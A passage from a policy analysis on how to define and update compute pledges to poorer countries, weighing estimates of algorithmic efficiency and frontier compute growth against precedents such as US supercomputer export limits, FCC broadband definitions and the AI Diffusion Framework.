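The minimum compute needed for basic use depends mainly on efficiency. If a health ministry needs answers of a certain quality for a certain number of callers, the workload stays the same while efficiency gains let each chip handle more of it, so an amount that was enough at signing should stay enough for as long as the chips work. For a country that wants parity, such as the ability to train models close to the best, the relevant measure is its share of compute. To keep that share constant for three years, its sponsor would have to raise the gift from 1,000 H100s to the equivalent of 64,000 to 125,000.

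The growth of the largest runs is fairly well established. The threefold gain in efficiency is much less certain, and it may not apply to a small cluster at all.

### Where the threefold figure comes from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard test collection. Their starting point was a scaling law:

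L = E + A ÷ P^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's prediction error, and P and D are its numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the error that no model can remove. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little text. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing P and D by a steady percentage each year, then looked for the rates that best fitted the data.

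"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three. Over three years, the unrounded rate gives a factor of about 20 instead of 27. A halving time of 4.5 months would give 256, and one of 14.3 months would give about 6.

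Ho has since become less confident in the estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay giving his own views, reports a recalculated interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The original method assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. One critic calculated that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

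### Why the estimates differ

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Much of that range comes from measuring different things.

The highest figures are for catch-up progress. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) defines this as how quickly developers can match an existing level of ability with less training compute. Frontier progress is a separate question of how much new methods improve the best models. A transfer recipient will nearly always be catching up.

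Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of ten benchmarks for models from 2023 to 2025. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median of these lines and almost 60-fold by a weighted average. But each line passes through only a handful of models, and the estimates for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

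A commenter called the method unreliable and pointed out that developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks. The commenter still agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the next year for one high score. Some of that speed comes from distillation, so a recipient without a strong teacher model would gain less.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models rather than training them. They multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between providers explain part of this fall. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers considered only open-weight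 models, which many companies can offer with little markup, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. After these adjustments, the price still fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concludes that the training and inference measurements agree, which would support the threefold figure for training. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the match is a coincidence. Byrnes attributes the fall in running costs mostly to developers distilling ever-better large models into small ones, and the training figure to a quite different cause. For a transfer, Byrnes's distinction is safer to follow, because a method that makes a model cheaper to run may do nothing for a team that wants to train its own.

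Byrnes thinks the cause is scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations gave less than a twofold gain, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. The large exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, was about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute.

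Extended to the training budgets of 2023, these results imply a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla finding that developers should train smaller models on more text account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as compute grows. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over roughly a decade could be as low as 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved in that time. Ho's essay points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the larger figures depend on extrapolating by a factor of around 100,000.

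Scale also makes the rate of efficiency gains depend on which architecture is the baseline. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts models with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of dense Transformers. A national team that already uses Transformers can't gain again from switching to them.

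Apart from those two changes, Byrnes puts the gain from core training methods since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Byrnes admits having no experience training language models, but as a check cites nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better methods, 2.5 from tuning the software to the machines and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year.

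Ho accepts that data and scale explain much of the measured progress. He guesses that progress across all of training, including reasoning training and other later stages, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in a year | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core training methods since 2018, without the Transformer and Chinchilla changes | 1.3× | 2× |
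| Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin* | Training, 2012–2023, at the scale of notable models | 2.1× | 9× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 27× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | Running open-weight models, 2024–2025, without hardware gains | About 3× | 27× |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10× | 1,000× |
| Scher, median | Catch-up in training, 2023–2025 | 16× | About 4,000× |
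| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up in training, 2023–2025 | About 60× | About 200,000× |

A team that trains a small model from scratch should probably plan on efficiency gains of twofold a year or less, but a team that can distil from a strong model might gain far more.

The threefold row may overstate how quickly a simple public service will need fewer chips. *The Price of Progress* found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models on a science test, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Hardware costs for a given performance fell about 30% a year, so everything else contributed only about a 1.2-fold gain a year for the lowest group, which compounds to 1.7-fold over three years. If that rate applied to the chatbot in the earlier example, it would still need about 65 of its 110 H100s after three years, compared with about four at threefold a year. A sponsor planning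 a floor shouldn't cut the number of chips in advance on the assumption of threefold gains.

### How fast the leaders are growing

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended summarising recent growth in training compute as four to five times a year, after finding similar trends for notable models, frontier models, top language models and the leading companies. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives five times a year for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of four to six, far narrower than any interval for efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same rate and calculates that, if it continued until 2030, the largest training runs would use about 3,000 times more compute.

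Other measures of the world's computing are growing at different rates. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

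In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page added a measure of capacity for "agentic" inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps). This capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6 times. The new measure also includes memory and the links between chips. An H100 is therefore falling behind newer chips faster than it is in arithmetic speed alone, at least for running agents.

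The table shows how a fixed cluster's share would change if these rates lasted three years. The figures for agentic inference and the world's stock each cover only one year of growth.

| Compared with | Growth in a year | Fall in the cluster's share over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 4–5× | 64–125× |
| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6× | 97× |
| Largest data centre | About 3.3× | 35× |
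| World's stock of AI compute | 3× | 27× |
| Chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 16× |

A promise to keep a country's "share of global compute" could thus mean very different amounts. The largest training run is also a strange comparison for most recipients. According to Epoch AI's customs data, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A country in West Africa may care more about whether it is falling behind the other countries that share the remaining 18%.

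### Pledges made in money

A pledge in dollars buys more computing power each year. If the cost of a given performance keeps falling 30% a year, $10 million will buy 2.9 times as much after three years. An H100-hour that rents for $2 today would then cost about 69 cents if rental prices fell at the same rate. They may not, because they also depend on demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

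Token prices have fallen faster than hardware prices. Epoch AI estimates that the price per token for a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Gundlach and colleagues get lower figures, partly because they count how many tokens a model uses, and newer models often use more. Even at their rate of fivefold a year, a fixed sum would buy 125 times as many answers of the same quality after three years.

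A sponsor can therefore make a pledge look larger by paying late. Suppose it promises $30 million over three years and pays most of it in the third. The country will receive more computing in total than if the sponsor had paid evenly, but it will have very little for the first two years.

Prepaid credits have the opposite problem. Fixing the price list at signing protects the recipient from increases, but if market prices fall fivefold a year, the recipient will pay 25 times the market price after two years. The recipient needs the right to pay the public price whenever it is lower.

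A fixed sum of money doesn't preserve parity either. Running the best available model on the benchmarks in *The Price of Progress* became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models were larger and generated more text before answering. On the science test, performance at a fixed price improved only about half as fast as performance overall. If "basic use" comes to mean the quality of service that people in rich countries expect, a fixed sum could become too small even as tokens get cheaper.

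The leading companies are also increasing their compute budgets quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At that quarter's rate of spending, the $1 billion to $3 billion proposed for the Global Fund would cover between nine days and four weeks of Anthropic's computing.

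Owning chips protects a recipient from price changes, but the chips still age. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that the newer B300 made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling. Donated H100s still run, but some new efficiency gains depend on features they lack, such as 4-bit arithmetic. Hardware costs also fall 30% a year, so a donor that still reported the original purchase price after three years would overstate the replacement cost almost threefold.

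### Whether recipients get the efficiency gains

The three-year calculation assumes that a recipient's engineers can use the same improvements as everyone else. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their method separates progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular developers.

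Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or more than threefold a year. But all ten major developers in the study got more from their compute than small developers did, with an advantage of 2.3-fold for DeepSeek and about 60-fold for Microsoft. A new national team would probably start at the small developers' level. For models below the frontier, proprietary techniques contributed about as much to efficiency as shared ones, so publication passes on only part of the gain.

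These advantages include good data and teacher models as well as better methods. Efficiency also varied widely among a single company's models, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles after adjusting for developer and date, so even a skilled team can't count on getting the best result every time.

Published methods still need people who can apply them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that large training runs are a hard engineering problem and that access to compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model. The Turkish team that reached less than 20% utilisation in Barcelona had both published methods and excellent chips.

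A cluster that never grows may also miss the gains that depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them, so progress eventually stops if compute is fixed. The paper also suggests that developers may have produced methods that favour large budgets because their own budgets were growing. If so, researchers who set out to help small clusters might find savings that the leading companies had little reason to look for.

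Downloading a finished model avoids most of these obstacles, because the recipient benefits from the developer's skill, data and large training run. Epoch AI's June brief found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *The Price of Progress* found that open models offered much of the best value at low and middle prices. A country can also gain from better methods without training anything. For example, Qwen3.6-27B needs one H100, while its predecessor needed ten.

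This route depends on companies continuing to publish their models under usable licences, which the sponsor may have no control over. The evidence is also weakest for many of the languages recipients need. Ho and colleagues measured progress on English text, and the main benchmarks in the later studies are also in English. A chatbot that answers in Hausa or Khmer may not have become cheaper at the same rate.

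## Fixed, scheduled and relative definitions

An agreement that lasts more than a year or two needs a rule for updating its numbers. The parties can fix a number and review it, agree in advance on a schedule of rising numbers, tie the amount to the frontier, or tie it to a task the recipient must be able to do. Export controls, safety law and telecoms policy offer precedents, although none was designed for donated compute.

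### A fixed number with a review

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* requires the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware improve. Article 97 grants the Commission this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, objects. Either body can also block an individual amendment.

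The Act gives no review date or formula, and "the state of the art" doesn't settle whether the number should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but growth in the number of models above it is a reason to raise it. A transfer floor has the same problem, because better algorithms justify a smaller floor if the purpose is basic use, while a growing frontier justifies a larger one if the purpose is parity. A review clause therefore has to state the number's purpose, or reviewers will end up arguing about that purpose.

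California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the law's definitions still fit and to send recommendations to the legislature. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before they start training that the law will cover them. It can only recommend changes, so the threshold of 10^26 operations stays in place until legislators vote to change it.

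In both systems, the old number stays in force if nobody acts. If the number is a floor meant to preserve parity, this would benefit the donor, because the promise gets cheaper to keep each year the review is delayed. The agreement could instead raise the number by a set percentage each year unless both sides agree otherwise.

### The supercomputer limits, 1992 to 2006

US controls on supercomputers provide the longest record of a computing limit under review. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe these controls in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress. The government measured machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and, from 1996, sorted countries into four tiers by security risk. Close allies needed no licence, while countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan faced a limit that the President could raise.

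| Year of change | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers in the China and Russia tier, 2,000 for military ones |
| 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about a decade. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 licensing threshold.

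To make the reviews rigorous, Congress passed a law in 1997 requiring the President to justify each increase with a report on whether foreign companies sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the report behind the increase to 190,000 MTOPS and found that it didn't properly cover any of the three. The administration had predicted that ten named companies would be selling servers of that power by early 2002, but when GAO asked the companies in May, only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability, because the computer industry, which had asked for the increase, had made its case informally.

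A transfer programme could easily repeat this mistake. The companies that know most about future chips often sell them, so a review that relies on their forecasts will tend to produce the number they want. An independent estimate costs little compared with the chips.

Raising the number also did not fix the unit's faults. In 1998, GAO's *Export Controls* explained that MTOPS indicated a machine's raw speed but not how well it would perform on a given application. By 2000, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO was also criticising MTOPS for leaving out how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory and how its processors were connected. TPP has the same gaps.

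Clustering was a bigger problem. GAO concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective because buyers could link many machines below the limit into a system above it. The State Department said clustering had made effective control impossible, but a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that a cluster couldn't match a stand-alone machine. A donor faces the reverse problem, since machines that add up to the promised total may not work well together.

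Supporters of MTOPS replied that it gave everyone a common measure and that an imperfect measure was better than none. They had a point while no agreed replacement existed. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard was available, but he kept them because the law required it. The law also named MTOPS, which made the unit harder to replace than the threshold.

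The replacement came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, which agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) dates the US changeover to 24 April 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance takes each processor's speed on numbers of 64 bits or more, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

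APP = sum of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others.

Even an agreed change of unit required several rounds of corrections. Eight days after the new rule appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) corrected four errors in it. The agency issued *Corrections to Rule that Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007) the following March and *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007) in June. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's justification again did not fully address the same three legal requirements.

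APP would be a poor measure of AI computing today. With equal weights, a GB300 GPU would score about a fiftieth of an H100. A transfer agreement should therefore let the parties change the unit as well as the number. Reporting in both units for a year would show whether the conversion had changed the amount promised.

The United States raised its limit in 2002 without the agreement of its Wassenaar partners, and State Department officials told GAO that this could make later agreements harder to reach. Acting alone would also cause problems in a shared fund, because if one donor changes its definition, the donors' contributions are no longer comparable.

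### Broadband, a floor that rose

The supercomputer limits were ceilings, so each increase gave buyers more freedom and cost the government no money. American broadband policy is a better guide to setting a floor. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, must report regularly on whether broadband is reaching all Americans, and it has repeatedly changed what counts as broadband.

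| Year | Minimum download speed | Minimum upload speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.2 megabits per second | 0.2 |
| 2010 | 4 | 1 |
| 2015 | 25 | 3 |
| 2024 | 100 | 20 |

The download minimum rose 500-fold in 25 years, or about 28% a year on average, but the FCC left it unchanged for eleven years, then five, then nine. A household could go from well served to unserved overnight with the same connection. After the 2015 change, 55 million Americans, or 17% of the population, lacked broadband as the FCC now defined it.

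The FCC based its figures on what households did online and what companies commonly sold, not on the fastest connection anyone had. This is a sensible model for a compute floor aimed at basic use. The minimum can rise as people expect better services, without having to keep up with the largest AI laboratories.

In December 2014, the FCC required rural phone companies that took certain subsidies to offer download speeds of 10 megabits per second and upload speeds of 1. The next month, it raised its definition of broadband to 25 and 3 but left the subsidy requirement unchanged. Ten companies then accepted about $1.5 billion a year to build at the lower speeds by the end of 2020. Their obligation was predictable, but many rural customers got new connections that were already below the official standard.

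A Global Fund could face the same problem if its standard for leaving tier 0 rose while existing grants stayed the same. Recipients would get everything the donors promised and still not meet the standard. To avoid this, the fund could apply a new standard only to new grants, or set aside money to top up old ones.

### Rising numbers agreed in advance

A schedule replaces the review with numbers that everyone can see at signing. BIS's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion included a schedule for data-centre companies that met its security conditions. Each approved company had its own limit in each country, in addition to the fixed country cap. The table shows four of the nine steps that BIS published, converted to H100s at 15,832 TPP each.

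| Period | Limit per company per country, in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

These limits apply to the total installed at any time, not to the amount added each quarter. The limit rose by about 20,000 H100s a quarter at first and by 50,000 a quarter from spring 2026, then stayed flat throughout 2027.

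BIS chose the numbers to keep these clusters about 12 months behind the size it expected companies to need for the most advanced models. It had therefore used a forecast to convert a relative definition into a schedule of fixed numbers. In its questions and answers, BIS said the three-year roadmap would give industry predictability. It named no figures for later years because security needs and the industry were changing. It planned to review the limits annually with three other departments.

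The early forecast looks reasonable. The largest known system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, mostly H100s, and the schedule would have allowed a cluster that size from July 2026, about 15 months later. But the 2027 figure looks much too low. If the largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2024, a cluster one year behind the largest at the end of 2027 would hold about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, five times the scheduled limit. BIS never enforced the Framework, so it is unknown whether the agency would have revised the limit.

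The ordinary country cap of 790 million TPP had no schedule, while an approved company's limit in a country would have risen from 80% of that cap to more than six times the cap. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Harithas (2025) criticised the country cap because it allowed fewer chips as chips improved. It allowed about 50,000 H100s, but only 21,987 B200s or 13,192 GB300s, and Harithas expected further hardware progress to effectively halve the GB300 figure by 2027.

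That calculation compares only the number of chips. The cap was set in TPP, and 13,192 GB300s would have had the same total TPP as 50,000 H100s. The country would have had about three-quarters fewer chips but lost only about a third of its 16-bit training speed.

The criticism is right that the cap shrank relative to the frontier. The cap of 50,000 H100s was a quarter of the largest system in March 2025. If the largest system's computing power kept doubling every seven months, the cap would be about 1% of it by the end of 2027.

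Readers can still misinterpret a published schedule if its unit is unclear. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from an Indian defence institute, argued that TPP should use Nvidia's higher speeds, which assume sparsity. That would give each H100 a score of 31,664 and cut the country cap to about 25,000 chips. This reading is wrong because BIS's measure excludes sparsity, but the same mistake would halve the number of chips allowed by every row of a schedule. A worked example for one named chip, printed beside the schedule, would prevent it.

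### Definitions that follow the frontier

A relative definition needs no forecast, because the amount it specifies changes with the frontier. To test what such a definition would mean for regulation, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* how many models would exceed various compute thresholds by 2028.

They started from Epoch AI's data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 and projected that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1 times a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from a forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3, from past growth in training compute. They assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the largest model each year taking between 5% and 50% of that training compute. They divided the training compute among model sizes in roughly the same proportions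 as in the past, then drew models at random until each size group had used up its share. They ran this simulation 1,000 times.

| Threshold | 2026 forecast (90% interval) | 2028 forecast (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total to date | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total to date | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| At least a tenth of the largest run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

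The rows are not directly comparable, because those for fixed thresholds count every model released so far and the relative one counts a single year. But the contrast remains when both are counted by year. The median forecasts imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028, while the number near the frontier stays at about 15 a year.

Some of that steadiness comes from the method. Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would keep dividing compute among relative sizes as they had before, which almost guarantees a roughly constant number of models near the top. The actual number varied from 7 to 19 a year between 2020 and 2023. The simulation's ranges include those past counts, but this is a weak test because the researchers built the simulation using data from the same years. They warn that the database leaves out many models, especially smaller ones, so the totals for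 fixed thresholds are probably too low.

The steady number helps a regulator, which can plan its staff around 15 new models a year. How many models cross the threshold doesn't matter to a donor, which has to pay for the compute. A threshold that always catches about 15 models rises as fast as the compute used in the largest run, fourfold to fivefold a year, and this makes the donor's bill unpredictable.

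A relative definition also depends on a figure that companies often keep secret. The two estimates of Grok 4's training compute used earlier, 5 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, differ by 28%. If a promise were a fixed share of the largest run, a gift of 1,000 chips under the lower estimate would be 1,280 under the higher one. The parties would need to specify whose estimate counts and on what date. Kumar and Manning suggest a similar approach for regulators, who could set a threshold based on the largest model at the start of a three-month period and keep it until the period ended.

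The Framework's control on models used a different reference point. It required a licence to export the parameters of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, but not if the model took less compute than someone would need to match the best open-weight model. The effective threshold was:

the larger of 10^26 operations and the compute needed to match the best open-weight model

One model "matched" another if it was as capable on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. As open-weight models improved, the threshold would rise without a new rule.

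"The compute needed" is hard to determine because it depends on whose methods one assumes, and efficiency varies widely even within one company. It is also different from the amount the open model's developer actually used. BIS expected the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to give technical opinions, and exporters could also classify their own models using official guidance. A small aid programme would struggle to make this assessment well. It could more simply promise enough hardware to run the best open-weight model, which it could work out from just the model's file size and its developer's advice.

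### Tying the amount to a task

That promise would also be a reference task, meaning a job that the recipient must be able to do however many chips it takes. The number of chips required would have grown at a manageable pace recently. Holding Kimi K2 took at least 12 H100s in 2025, and holding Kimi K3 took at least 20 a year later. The agreement would have to specify whether it required this minimum or the larger number the developer recommends.

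A limit can also be based on the computing that a fixed task requires. A study that the US government commissioned in 1995 recommended this for supercomputers, with limits based on important military applications. This makes sense because the needs of a particular job don't rise with the market. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a claim that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS machine. By 2002 the limit was about 200 times higher, although the computing needed to design an F-22 had not changed.

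The approach requires analysis, though, and GAO found that successive administrations had not worked out which military uses to control at each level of performance. The analysis is easier for a transfer programme because the provider can ask the recipient what it wants to run. The parties would then need to set the number of users, answer quality and waiting time, and repeat the test each year on current hardware.

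### The 1,000-chip gift after three years

The table applies each rule to the gift of 1,000 H100s, counted as capacity available in a given year. It assumes that H100 time costs $2 an hour at signing and that this price falls 30% a year, in line with hardware costs. The scheduled amount rises 43% a year, which is what a constant budget would buy at those prices. The reference task is the chatbot from the earlier example, enlarged to serve about 90 million people so that it needs 1,000 chips at the start. The lower figures for this task assume that efficiency triples each year, and the higher ones assume the 1.2-fold annual gains that *The Price of Progress* implies for the simplest models.

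| Rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Yearly cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, unchanged at review | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $6 million |
| Schedule | 1,430 | 2,040 | 2,920 | $17.5 million |
| Constant share of the largest training run | 4,000–5,000 | 16,000–25,000 | 64,000–125,000 | $385–751 million |
| Reference task | 330–840 | 110–700 | 37–590 | $0.2–3.5 million |

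All four definitions initially cost the donor $17.5 million a year. Under the fixed number, that cost falls by two-thirds. This definition suits a recipient that only runs basic services, but not one that wants to train competitive models. The fixed number can be applied without outside data until the review.

The schedule gives the recipient nearly three times as much computing for the same yearly budget, and both sides know the number of chips from the start. The donor bears the price risk. If rental prices didn't fall, the third-year bill would be about $51 million. A schedule in dollars would pass that risk to the recipient.

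Only the constant share preserves parity, but it gives the donor the least certainty about its costs. These depend on how much a few companies decide to spend and on outsiders' estimates of that spending.

With a reference task, the donor keeps nearly all the benefit of progress. The recipient gets the same chatbot in year three as in year one, on far fewer chips, even if people elsewhere by then expect something much better. But the recipient is protected if efficiency gains are slow, because the donor must supply whatever the task needs. The parties could share the benefit more evenly by agreeing that capacity never falls below the original 1,000 chips. The country could then use any capacity freed by efficiency gains for more users or a larger model.

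### Are relative promises open-ended?

A finance ministry would object to signing a promise whose cost depends on other people's spending. The table suggests this objection is correct for a share of the frontier, since the yearly bill would grow 22- to 43-fold in three years even with prices falling. Making the same promise to all 92 vulnerable countries the UN has in mind would by then cost $35 billion to $69 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion to $3 billion proposed for the whole Global Fund.

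A cap on the gift's growth is an obvious remedy, but it can in effect turn a relative definition into a schedule. If the gift can at most double each year while the frontier grows four to five times, the cap will apply every year and the share will never determine the gift's size. It would be more honest to publish the schedule than to tell the recipient it has a promise of parity.

A time lag would help the donor plan. If the promise were tied to the largest training run of two years earlier, the donor would know its obligations two years ahead, and researchers would have had time to improve their estimates of that run. But the cost would still grow at the same rate as the frontier, with a two-year delay.

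The lag may also cause political problems. Harithas warned that well-funded countries would resent a US policy that deliberately kept them a generation behind. A donor that promises a minimum two years behind the frontier does not stop anyone from going further, but people will probably compare its promise to such a policy.

The objection is much weaker if the promise is relative to the donor's own resources. The Framework, for example, let its most trusted data-centre companies place up to 7% of their total AI computing in any one country outside the allied group, and up to 25% in all such countries together. A company knows how much computing it has, so it could apply the rule without estimating the size of anyone else's training run. The UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income is similar, although only a handful of donors meet it.

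If the rule were used as a floor, it might commit a cloud company with a million H100-equivalents to provide at least 0.1% of them, or 1,000. If the company's fleet tripled each year, the gift would reach 27,000 after three years, but it would still be 0.1% of the fleet. The recipient would take on a different risk, that the gift would stop growing if the fleet did. The recipient would also need an auditor to confirm the size of the fleet, which many companies keep secret.
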